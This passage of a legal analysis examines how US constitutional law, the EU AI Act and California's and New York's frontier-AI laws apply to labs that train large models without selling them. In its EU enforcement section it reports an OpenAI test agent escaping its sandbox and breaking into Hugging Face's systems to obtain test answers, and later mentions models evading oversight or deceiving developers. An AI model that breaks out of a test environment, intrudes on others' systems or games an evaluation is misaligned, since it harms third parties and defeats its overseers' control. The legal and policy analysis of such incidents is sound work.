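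A careful drafter would change the description, for example by requiring monitoring software from anyone who connects a computer to the internet. The duty would then depend on connecting, and the teacher could avoid it by going offline. Driesen's point about descriptions applies here, and a court might disregard the wording if it covered nearly everyone in the country. The court would have a harder time rejecting a narrower rule for businesses that run large numbers of servers.

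Most companies have less protection than the teacher because they already engage in commerce. The Affordable Care Act also required larger employers to offer insurance to their staff. A federal appeals court upheld that duty under the commerce power in *Liberty University v. Lew* (2013) because every employer is already in the labour market. The same reasoning would apply to a supermarket chain that objected to monitoring its servers, even though it has nothing to do with AI training.

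*NFIB* limits only Congress. States have a general power to make laws for health and safety, and Massachusetts had required most adults to have health insurance since 2007.

### Taxing people who decline

Roberts and the four liberal justices upheld the payment owed by people without insurance because it worked like a tax. The Internal Revenue Service collected it, the amount depended mostly on income, and people who paid it had broken no law. It also left them a real choice about whether to buy insurance. Roberts cited estimates that someone earning $35,000 would owe about $60 a month in 2016, while insurance would cost about $400. He added that people can't escape taxes by doing nothing, and that the Constitution mentions taxes on everyone simply for existing.

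Congress could therefore charge $50 a year to every household that didn't join the monitoring scheme. The retired teacher would probably have no constitutional defence, but she could pay the $50 and ignore the scheme. The government couldn't punish her for that choice, so a tax would work poorly if the scheme needs everyone to take part.

The same weakness would affect a tax on training that Congress waived for developers who let the government test their models. At the rate suggested earlier, $1 for every 10^20 operations, the tax on a run of 10^26 operations would be $1 million. The run itself costs about $140 million, so a developer who disliked testing could pay the tax and add less than 1% to the bill. At $100 for every 10^20 operations, the tax would be $100 million, and few developers would refuse the tests.

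A rate that high could be challenged as a punishment rather than a tax. In 1922 the Supreme Court struck down a federal tax on employers of child labour, in a case Roberts used for comparison. A company that knowingly employed one child for one day owed 10% of its profits for the year, and Labor Department inspectors helped enforce the tax. Courts have since become much more tolerant of taxes that discourage conduct, but Congress would still be wise to tie the rate to the size of the training run, apply it regardless of the developer's state of mind, and leave collection to the tax authorities.

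The Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes among the states by population, and the Supreme Court treats taxes on property as direct. A tax on each operation is a tax on an activity, so Congress could charge the same rate everywhere. A yearly tax on owning chips looks more like a property tax, so the unplugged chips in the warehouse are a difficult case under the taxing power as well. To raise $1 billion through a direct tax, Congress would have to collect about $1.9 million from Vermont, which has about 0.19% of the population. If one small laboratory there owned all the state's chips, it would owe the whole amount.

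A valid tax can support a registry. In 1937 the Supreme Court upheld a $200 annual tax on gun dealers, who had to register to pay it. The Department of Justice cites that case and a 1953 ruling on a gambling tax as proof that Congress can make taxpayers fill in forms. A tax could support a registry of large training runs in the same way, but the registry would last only as long as the tax did. When Congress cut the payment for going without health insurance to zero from 2019, the rest of the mandate's text stayed in place but no longer had any effect.

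### Companies that merely exist

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 is the nearest thing to a duty on bystanders that courts have recently tested. Criminals often hide money in shell companies whose owners nobody can identify, so the Act requires companies to tell the Treasury who controls them or owns at least 25% of them. As Congress wrote it, the Act covers more than 30 million domestic companies and sets fines of up to $500 a day for failing to report.

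The duty arises because someone has filed papers to create a company under state law, whether or not the company buys, sells or employs anyone. Texas Top Cop Shop's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari Before Judgment* (2026) argues that the Act therefore regulates companies "merely because they exist", and that Roberts's reasoning forbids this. The challengers include a cattle business and the Libertarian Party of Mississippi.

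Courts disagreed about the Act for almost two years:

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2024 | Federal trial court, Alabama | The Act is unconstitutional; the ruling protects only the plaintiffs |
| 3 December 2024 | Federal trial court, Texas | The Act is probably unconstitutional; the judge blocks it nationwide |
| 23 December 2024 | Fifth Circuit | One panel of judges lifts the Texas block |
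| 26 December 2024 | Fifth Circuit | Another panel restores it |
| 23 January 2025 | Supreme Court | The Court lifts the block during the appeal |
| 16 December 2025 | Eleventh Circuit | The Act is constitutional, reversing the Alabama ruling |
| 5 October 2026 | Supreme Court | The Court declines to hear either case |

The Alabama judge regarded incorporation as an isolated act that is not itself commercial. He also found that the Act covers companies with no link to interstate commerce, according to Mondaq's *CTA Update*. Law360's *Texas Top Cop Shop v. Garland* (2024) reported that the first Fifth Circuit panel thought the government had made a "strong showing" that it could defend the Act. That view was provisional, and the Fifth Circuit has since put the appeal on hold.

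The Eleventh Circuit described the regulated activity differently, holding that the Act in effect prohibits anonymous business dealings, which are economic and have a large combined effect on commerce. The court added that the Act is "directed at the ownership and maintenance of corporations" (quoted in WICPA, *Corporate Transparency Act, source of BOI reporting mandate, held constitutional*, 2025). This second point is easier to challenge than the first, because owning a company that does nothing isn't obviously more active than owning nothing. Still, people rarely create a company without a financial or legal purpose.

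If the Eleventh Circuit is right, Congress could require every company to report once a year whether it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A self-supplying lab that had done so would have to say so, because the duty would apply to companies whether or not they trade. This may be the simplest way for Congress to find such a lab. The requirement should cover companies of every size, unlike the Corporate Transparency Act, which exempts those with more than 20 employees and over $5 million in revenue.

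Congress could not safely rely on this ruling to go much further. Reporting a fact is a much lighter burden than joining a monitoring scheme. The challengers also had to show that the Act was invalid in every application, which is very hard to do. A lab that traded with nobody could still challenge the Act as applied to it, particularly since the Eleventh Circuit described companies as "active in the stream of commerce". The ruling binds federal courts only in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the cases is not an endorsement of it.

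The government has stopped enforcing the Act against American companies. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies and their owners, and it made the exemption final in August 2026. The statute hasn't changed, so a later administration could bring the duty back, as National Law Review's *Corporate Transparency Act Update* (2026) notes. A court might restore it sooner. According to Dickinson Wright's *Is The Corporate Transparency Act Making A Comeback?* (2026), twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October 2026, arguing that the Treasury cannot use its exemption power to excuse 99.9% of the companies Congress covered.

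Because the exemption left only foreign companies with a duty to report, the government now defends the Act as a regulation of foreign companies. The Department of Justice argues that a foreign company registering to do business in a US state resembles a person or cargo entering the country, and that Congress may set terms for entry. It adds that the power over foreign commerce can support reporting duties even on foreigners who aren't economically active, and cites laws from 1798 and 1940 that required foreigners in the United States to register with the government.

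On that argument, Congress could require a French developer that registers in California to report the models it trains in France, even before it has any American customers. The developer might avoid the duty by working through an American subsidiary, which would count as a domestic company. If California law allowed it, the developer could also sell access from France without registering, though Congress could then regulate the sales.

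### Pesticides, raisins and the freedom to leave

A developer that sells something has clearly entered commerce, so it can't rely on *NFIB*. Its best constitutional argument may rest on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Governments often reply that a company that wants to keep its property can leave the market. Two Supreme Court cases show when that reply works.

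In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the property was research data. A company must submit health and safety data to get the federal registration it needs to sell a pesticide in the United States. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million producing such data. It objected to a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

The Court agreed that trade secrets are property, but held that whether disclosing them was a taking depended on when Monsanto had submitted them. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so disclosing secrets submitted then could be a taking. From 1978 the law expressly allowed disclosure. Monsanto knew this when it applied and received a valuable registration in return, so disclosing secrets submitted under that law was not a taking. It could have kept its secrets by selling the product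 only abroad. The Court required the conditions to be rationally related to a legitimate government interest, which is an easy test to meet.

The property at issue in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) was raisins. To keep prices up, a federal committee could order the industry to set aside part of each year's crop for the government. It set the share at 47% one year and 30% the next. The committee sold the reserve or gave it away and returned any profit to the growers, who got nothing for the second year. Marvin and Laura Horne, who grew and packed raisins in California, refused to hand theirs over. The government demanded about $480,000 for the missing raisins and a penalty of just over $200,000.

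Eight justices agreed that this was a taking. The government relied on *Monsanto* and argued that the Hornes could plant other crops or sell their grapes for wine. Roberts answered that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can withhold until people give up their rights. He distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are dangerous, while raisins are "a healthy snack".

Chip exports fit *Monsanto* better. The government controls advanced chips because of what some buyers could do with them, and an exporter knows the conditions before it applies for a license. In 1904 the Court upheld a ban on importing low-grade tea, holding that nobody has a constitutional right to trade with foreign countries. The conditions imposed in January 2026 on chip sales to China, such as screening customers and capping shipments, limit how companies use their property without taking any of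 it.

Some conditions would be much harder to defend, even for exports. If BIS granted licences only to companies that gave the Pentagon one chip in ten, the free chips would do nothing to stop diversion and would closely resemble the reserve raisins. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. That deal has more specific legal problems, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bans fees for licence applications.

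Selling model access to Americans looks more like selling raisins, because federal law doesn't generally require a licence for it and the companies already have customers. This has limited effect, since most proposed duties on developers take no property. A rule that a developer must test its model, keep records or fix a security flaw is ordinary regulation, and the government doesn't have to show that the developer agreed to it. The difference between the two cases matters when the government wants something the developer owns, such as secret training methods, a copy of the weights or free computing time.

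The closest precedent for trade secrets may be *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand, in order of quantity, and reserved the right to publish the lists. A federal appeals court held that this was a taking, even though tobacco is dangerous. The companies received no new benefit in return, only permission to continue a lawful business. A law that made developers publish their training methods would face the same objection. Requiring confidential reports to an agency is legally safer, because a secret keeps most of its value if only the government knows it.

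It is less clear whether the government would owe compensation for requiring a copy of the weights. Like Monsanto's data, the copy could help officials judge whether a product is safe, and the developer would still have the original. The government would have a fairly strong case if testers used the copy only for tests and then deleted it. If the Pentagon kept the copy for its own work, the developer could claim compensation. It probably couldn't prevent the transfer, because the Fifth Amendment lets the government take property for a public purpose as long as it pays for it.

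Congress could try to move model sales into the *Monsanto* category by requiring a licence for them. Mark and Scher discuss such systems, in which a developer would need approval before training or releasing a model, much as manufacturers need approval for drugs and aircraft designs. The licence would then be valuable, but if that alone made it a government benefit, the government could turn any trade into a benefit by banning it first. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning for raisins in *Horne*. The outcome would probably depend on evidence of danger. A licence for models that can help design pathogens is much closer to a pesticide registration than a licence for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations is.

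Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to specify what entitlement a lab has to develop a model and when that entitlement begins. If a statute promises a licence to anyone who passes certain tests, a lab that passes has a legal interest that the government can't withdraw without a fair procedure. If the statute leaves the decision to an official's discretion, the lab has a weaker claim to defend in court but also less reason to accept the conditions.

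Conditions on sales are lawful because a company is free to stop selling, so an AI lab can lawfully avoid them by no longer selling access to its model. When a company withdraws a pesticide from sale, people stop spraying it, but a lab that stops selling access can keep using its model internally, and may use it more because it has computing power to spare. Some of the most worrying uses of a model, such as training its successors, don't require customers.

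### Conditions on federal money

The government has more freedom to set conditions when it is the customer. The Procurement Act of 1949 lets the President set policies for federal buying, and courts have generally required only that these policies have a "reasonably close nexus" to economy and efficiency. The Institute for Law & AI calls this standard lenient and thinks courts would probably uphold an executive order that put safety conditions into every federal contract related to AI.

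The government could do this by amending the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which already prescribes standard clauses for many kinds of purchase. A company that sells refrigerators to the government, for example, must accept clauses on tracking ozone-depleting chemicals. A clause for AI contractors could require outside audits during training or forbid them from releasing an unreviewed advanced model. It could also require them to report every purchase and sale of advanced chips.

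Recent cases suggest that the standard has become stricter. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19, and three federal appeals courts refused to let him enforce the order. They doubted that a law about efficient purchasing let the President manage the health of contractors' workers. A safety test for a model that an agency is about to buy is much more closely connected to purchasing than the vaccine order was. But the President might need Congress to authorise tests of every other model the same company trains, because their connection to purchasing is weaker.

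The Institute thinks the President has less authority over grants, because the power to spend belongs to Congress. Agencies still have considerable discretion in running grant programmes. Under Executive Order 14110, recipients of federal research money were to follow a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The framework was meant to influence DNA suppliers through customers who received grants, even if the suppliers received none themselves.

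Conditions can also outlast the work that the government pays for. Chipmakers that accept subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 must limit their expansion in China for ten years. But the Constitution restricts conditions that control what recipients say. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring American groups that received money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. Congress could pay a lab to test its models, but probably couldn't require the lab to endorse an official view of AI risk as a condition of the money.

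A company can avoid all these conditions by declining the money. That is easy for a lab with wealthy investors and no public customers, and regulators may worry most about such a lab. Companies that refuse have sometimes lost more than the contract, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, but a lab that has never worked for the government has less to lose.

States have more protection from this kind of pressure than companies do, again because of *NFIB*. The Affordable Care Act threatened states with the loss of all their federal Medicaid money, more than 10% of an average state's budget, if they did not extend the programme to more people. Seven justices held that this threat was coercive. Congress could offer states new money to impose the monitoring duty that Congress itself can't impose on the retired teacher, but it couldn't threaten to cut off their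 Medicaid funds if they refused.

To reach labs that take no federal money, the Institute suggests forbidding federal contractors and grant recipients from doing business with companies that ignore the safety conditions. It calls this novel and aggressive but thinks it would probably survive in court. Congress passed a similar restriction for telecoms in 2018. Since 2020, federal agencies generally can't contract with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment, even if they use it only for private work.

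Applied to AI, such a ban could cover a lab that owns its chips by restricting the lab's suppliers. A chip company with federal contracts would have to choose between keeping them and supplying a lab that refused to test its models, and most would keep the contracts. The lab could still train on the chips it already had, so the ban would start to affect it only when it needed replacements or repairs.

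## The EU AI Act and models that are never placed on the market

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (Regulation 2024/1689) sets duties specifically for developers of large AI models. But most of those duties still depend on commerce, because they apply to models that a developer places on the EU market. A lab that keeps its model to itself may have no duties under the Act, however much compute it used to train it.

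### A law about the internal market

The EU, like the US Congress, has only the powers that its founding documents give it. The Act relies mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to keep the single market working. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. The EU feared that member states would split the European market by writing their own AI rules.

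The Act distinguishes models from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. An AI system is something people can use, such as a chatbot, made of one or more models and the software around them. Article 2(1) covers anyone who places a model or a system on the EU market, wherever they are established. It also covers anyone who puts a system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU, but it has no equivalent wording for models.

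Under Article 3(9), placing a model on the market means making it available on the EU market for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The definition of general-purpose models in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

Two further exclusions protect research. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service only for scientific research. A lab that builds a model purely to study how language models store facts can rely on this exclusion for as long as it uses the model that way. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its release, so a company working on its next chatbot can rely on it only until launch.

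### The 10^25 threshold and the two-week notice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, intends to apply the Act to developers. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The developer must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

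Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk". Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it is less capable than its compute suggests, but the duties continue while the Commission decides.

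Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers have to reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The run of 32,500 H100s calculated earlier would produce:

1.01 × 10^26 ÷ 90 ≈ 1.12 × 10^24 FLOP a day

The training run would pass 10^25 FLOP on the ninth day. But if the lab had settled its plans a month before starting, its notice would be due about two weeks before training began, though it wouldn't need permission to start. The lab must give its estimate of the compute to two significant figures and explain its method, and the Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

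The AI Act requires a notice before there is anything to sell, which is odd for a law about markets. Lawmakers can't have meant the exception in Article 3(63) for models in development to cover every model still in training, as it would if read literally, because Recital 112 explains that developers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. The Commission treats everything from the main training run onwards as one lifecycle and refers to labs that train a model "with a view to placing" it on the market.

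A lab therefore has duties during training if it plans to sell its model, but probably has none if it plans to keep the model in-house. If it decided a year later to sell the model after all, it would have to notify the Commission then, long after training had finished.

### What Recital 97 exempts

Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles but not to override those articles. Recital 97 contains the Act's most specific wording on internal use. It first provides that a developer who builds its own model into its own system, and sells that system or puts it into service, has placed the model on the market.

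Under the recital's next sentence, the duties for models "should in any case not apply" to a developer's own model on two conditions: the developer uses it only for internal work that is not "essential" to serving customers, and the use does not affect people's rights. A model that drafts minutes of staff meetings would probably meet both conditions. A model that sorts job applications would fail the second, because it affects the applicants' rights.

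The Commission infers from this exemption that other internal uses are covered. Under its guidelines, a company places a model on the market if, for example, it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to serving others or that affect people's rights in the EU. This is a reasonable reading, but exempting some internal uses does not automatically bring the rest under the Act. A company contesting a fine would argue that a model is placed on the market under Article 3 only if the company "supplies" it on a market, and that using its own software does not do this.

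*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) collects the arguments on both sides. One argument for the Commission's position is that the EU's deforestation regulation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity. Pistillo accepts that this stretches the natural meaning of "placing on the market" and leaves little difference between that phrase and "putting into service".

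Pistillo finds the sentence on integration in Recital 97 more persuasive. If a lab in Munich builds a coding assistant on an unreleased model and gives it to its engineers, the lab has put a system into service for its own use, so the model inside it would count as placed on the market. This would cover nearly every useful internal model, because weights can do little until someone builds software around them.

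The order of the two sentences weakens this argument. The exemption for internal processes comes straight after the rule on integration, and the words "in any case" suggest that the exemption takes priority. If so, the coding assistant would bring the model under the Act only if the lab's products depended on it.

### Labs that research, build or stay away

Suppose a lab in Grenoble uses 10^26 FLOP to train its own model, uses the model only for experiments in materials science and publishes the results. It provides no product or service, so Recital 97 exempts the lab as long as the work doesn't affect anyone's rights. The lab may also qualify under Article 2(6), but only if it developed the model specifically for science. That would be hard to show if the lab also used a general-purpose model for its accounts.

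The boundary of scientific research is unclear. Pistillo looks for guidance in the EU's chemicals regulation, which has lighter rules for scientific research done under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. The regulation separately defines research aimed at developing products. By analogy, training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would be scientific research, while finding ways to train models more efficiently would be product research. But Pistillo recognises that scale is a doubtful test for AI, because some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at CERN's particle collider.

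The case is harder if the lab uses its model to build a later product. Suppose model A writes much of model B's training code and generates part of its training data, and the lab then sells access to B across Europe. The Act plainly covers B, but whether it covers A depends on whether A's work was "essential" for providing B, and neither the Act nor the guidelines define that word.

The lab would argue that its engineers could have done the same work, and that providing a service means running it, not developing it. The Commission could reply that without A, customers would have a much worse B or none at all. This reply gets stronger as AI takes over more of the research, because a lab whose staff mainly check A's work would struggle to argue that A is inessential. Article 2(8) would not help the lab much, because it exempts work on B before B's release, and A is a tool already in use.

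The status of A matters all the more because of how the Commission counts compute. When a developer distils a large model into a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes the computation that generated its private training data, but not the computation that trained the larger model. Suppose A has a trillion weights and B has 100 billion. Generating text takes about two operations per weight per fragment, against six for training. If A writes a trillion fragments, and B trains on these and four trillion others, B's total is:

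(2 × 10^12 × 10^12) + (6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24 FLOP

B stays below the threshold even though A took 10^26 FLOP to train. If A is also exempt as an inessential internal tool, neither model automatically triggers the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could still designate B as a model with systemic risk, but it would first have to find out how capable B is.

If B were above the threshold, the Commission might learn about A through the code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to describe how they will use other AI models to develop a covered model further. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

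The Act does not cover a foreign lab that never serves the EU. For example, a lab in Texas with no European customers, partners or staff has placed nothing on the EU market, however large its training runs are. The Act also has no counterpart to the rule under which the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American tools, so the lab remains outside the Act even if TSMC made its chips with Dutch machines.

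However, if the Texas lab supplied its model to a Canadian company that built it into a product for sale in Germany, the Commission would treat the lab as the model's provider. The lab could avoid this by clearly excluding any use in the EU, and the duties would then pass to the Canadian company.

Article 2(1)(c) of the AI Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Pistillo suggests that sharing an internal system's research results with European colleagues might meet this condition. The Act's rules for AI systems would then apply, though not necessarily its rules for models.

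The AI Act treats a lab that sells in the EU the same whether it rents or owns its computing power, even if it trains in the United States. A lab that supplies its own computing power and has no product could stay outside the Act most easily, because its model could not be essential to a product.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It now has four main powers:

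| Article | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself |
| 93 | Request safety measures or the model's withdrawal from the market |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, so a lab that has placed nothing on the market can deny that the Commission is allowed to question it. The Commission might then need the requested information to prove the lab wrong. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act avoids this problem because it covers "any person". A lab with no sales would also risk a fine of at most €15 million, which is little compared with a training run that costs $140 million.

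The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during tests. In July an OpenAI agent taking a hacking test escaped from its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. It broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and reported three similar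 intrusions. Both companies had briefed the Commission, which found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such tests, since Article 2(8) excludes testing before release unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. This reading is hard to reconcile with the text, because a model that breaks into a company's computers has not been supplied to a market.

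The Commission would have a better argument if the agent ran on a model that OpenAI already sold in the EU, because the duties would continue through later tests. If OpenAI was preparing the model for release, the Commission could argue that the test was part of the model's lifecycle. Neither argument would work against a lab that meant to keep its model off the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

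Lawmakers had a chance to settle the question when they amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also based on Article 114, was meant to simplify how companies and governments carry out the Act. It covered matters such as staff training and sexual images made without consent. The 2025 guidelines appear to remain the Commission's main statement on internal use. In September, Andrš's *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) still warned companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act.

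### Whether a market law should govern research

Critics see the Act's treatment of unreleased models as a serious gap. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that lawmakers wrote the Act for finished models, while the OpenAI agent did its damage during internal testing. A lab's best model is often one it has not released. Pistillo cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that internal models are on average about two months ahead of public ones. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. If a lab uses an unreleased model to train its successors, the risk may grow without any sale.

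The counterargument is that a law about trade between member states should not regulate research. The Court of Justice has enforced limits on Article 114 before. In 2000 it annulled a ban on nearly all tobacco advertising, partly because forbidding advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did nothing to help trade. A lab could argue that regulating a model nobody sells does nothing for the single market. A practical objection is that scientists would have to do paperwork for experiments that may never lead to a product.

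Article 114 also lets the EU act when national laws are likely to diverge, which weakens the legal objection to regulating models that are never placed on the market. Laws might diverge if, for example, France began licensing internal models and Germany did not. EU machinery law already covers a factory that builds a machine for its own use, and the AI Act likewise covers a company that builds an AI system for its own use.

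The practical objection is strong against rules for every experimental model but much weaker against rules that apply only above 10^25 FLOP. A training run of that size would cost about $14 million at the price assumed earlier, so few university researchers would have to file a notice. Lawmakers could close most of the gap by extending the Act's wording on systems to models above the threshold. Putting such a model into service for one's own use in the EU would then trigger the duties, though the Texas lab would still be outside the Act.

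China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, have a clearer scope. They apply to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, and expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without doing so. A company that serves the public must also train its models on lawfully obtained data, and it needs a security assessment if its service could sway public opinion. But the measures contain no compute threshold and no test of whether an internal model is essential to a product. A Chinese lab could use model A to build model B, offer only B to the public, and keep A outside the measures.

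## California and New York laws on frontier developers

The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress but leaves the states a general power to make laws for health, safety and welfare. A state can therefore regulate AI training that involves no sale, export or product launch. California and New York have used this power to place duties on companies that train the largest models, and some of the duties apply even if nobody outside the company uses the model.

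California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was amended to be close to California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to training much more directly than federal export or emergency law does, but their heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue.

### When a lab becomes a frontier developer

California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these definitions almost word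 for word.

Because the law counts the compute a developer intends to use, it applies from the start of training. A lab that planned to run 32,500 H100s for 90 days would become a frontier developer on the first day, although the run would not pass 10^26 operations until the last. If the lab planned to stop after 89 days, the run would end just below the threshold and the law would not apply.

Neither state's definition of a frontier developer mentions sales or commerce, whereas the federal FRONTIER Act would cover only developers operating in interstate or foreign commerce. New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, while California's definition doesn't mention California.

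### What the two laws require

| Duty | Developers covered | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report when releasing a new frontier model | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Revenue above $500 million | Yes | Yes |
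| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Revenue above $500 million | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Revenue above $500 million | No | Yes |

The safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight systems. The developer must also review its safeguards before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. These duties apply whether or not the model is essential to a product, the test that makes the EU's position on internal models uncertain.

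Developers largely decide what their frameworks contain. A California State Assembly committee explained that the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. The duty to send summaries has a similar weakness, because it covers "any assessment" of risk from internal use but does not specify how often or how thoroughly the company must assess that risk.

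New York's disclosure statement is closer to a registration requirement. A large developer may not develop a frontier model even partly in New York without a current statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but it doesn't have to describe any training run. President Biden's order required developers to report how large their runs were, but neither state does, so officials have no routine way to find out who has passed the threshold.

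The duty to report incidents is narrow too. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was reported hurt, for example, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. As under the FRONTIER Act, some attempts by a model to deceive its developer also count, but not if they happen in a test designed to provoke them.

### How a lab without revenue avoids the main duties

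New York originally identified large developers by their computing costs, which had to exceed $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law copies California's test of more than $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year.

At the price assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, which exceeds both of the old amounts. Under the amended law, however, the owning lab doesn't need a safety framework or have to send summaries of internal risks if it keeps its model in-house and has no other business, because it then has no revenue. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue.

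Such labs are plausible. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars while planning to release nothing before it had built superintelligence. A lab inside a rich company differs because its parent's revenue counts. Both states' definitions of affiliates cover direct as well as indirect control, which avoids the apparent drafting error in the FRONTIER Act.

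A lab below the revenue limit must still report critical safety incidents and must not tell material lies about catastrophic risk, but the civil penalties in both laws apply only to large developers. California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million before the amendment, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's attorney general might still ask a court to order a smaller lab to comply, but would be using older powers over businesses that repeatedly break the law, so the lab would risk little by failing to report once.

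### What the 10^26 threshold misses

The threshold also excludes capable models from high-revenue companies, including most of Anthropic's 2026 releases, as Kaplan disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Some of the excluded releases set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so a fair comparison requires compute figures that include it. Kaplan's figures do, according to the LessWrong forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), which cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. A commenter on the post noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more than 10^26 operations.

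If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, but only its largest models are frontier models. Its framework and its reports to the state would have to cover Fable but could leave out most of its other 2026 releases. A competitor that trained models as good as those other releases with the same amount of compute, and never built a larger one, would have no duties under either law.

McCandlish similarly said that relying on the threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, and that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53 (ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). Since June 2026, the company has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

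A lower compute threshold would help for a while, but developers will keep finding ways to train good models with less compute. ITHome reports that Kaplan favours combining several measures, including tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build its successor. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions each year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that they can't at present, since public estimates of Claude's training compute had been too high.

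### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

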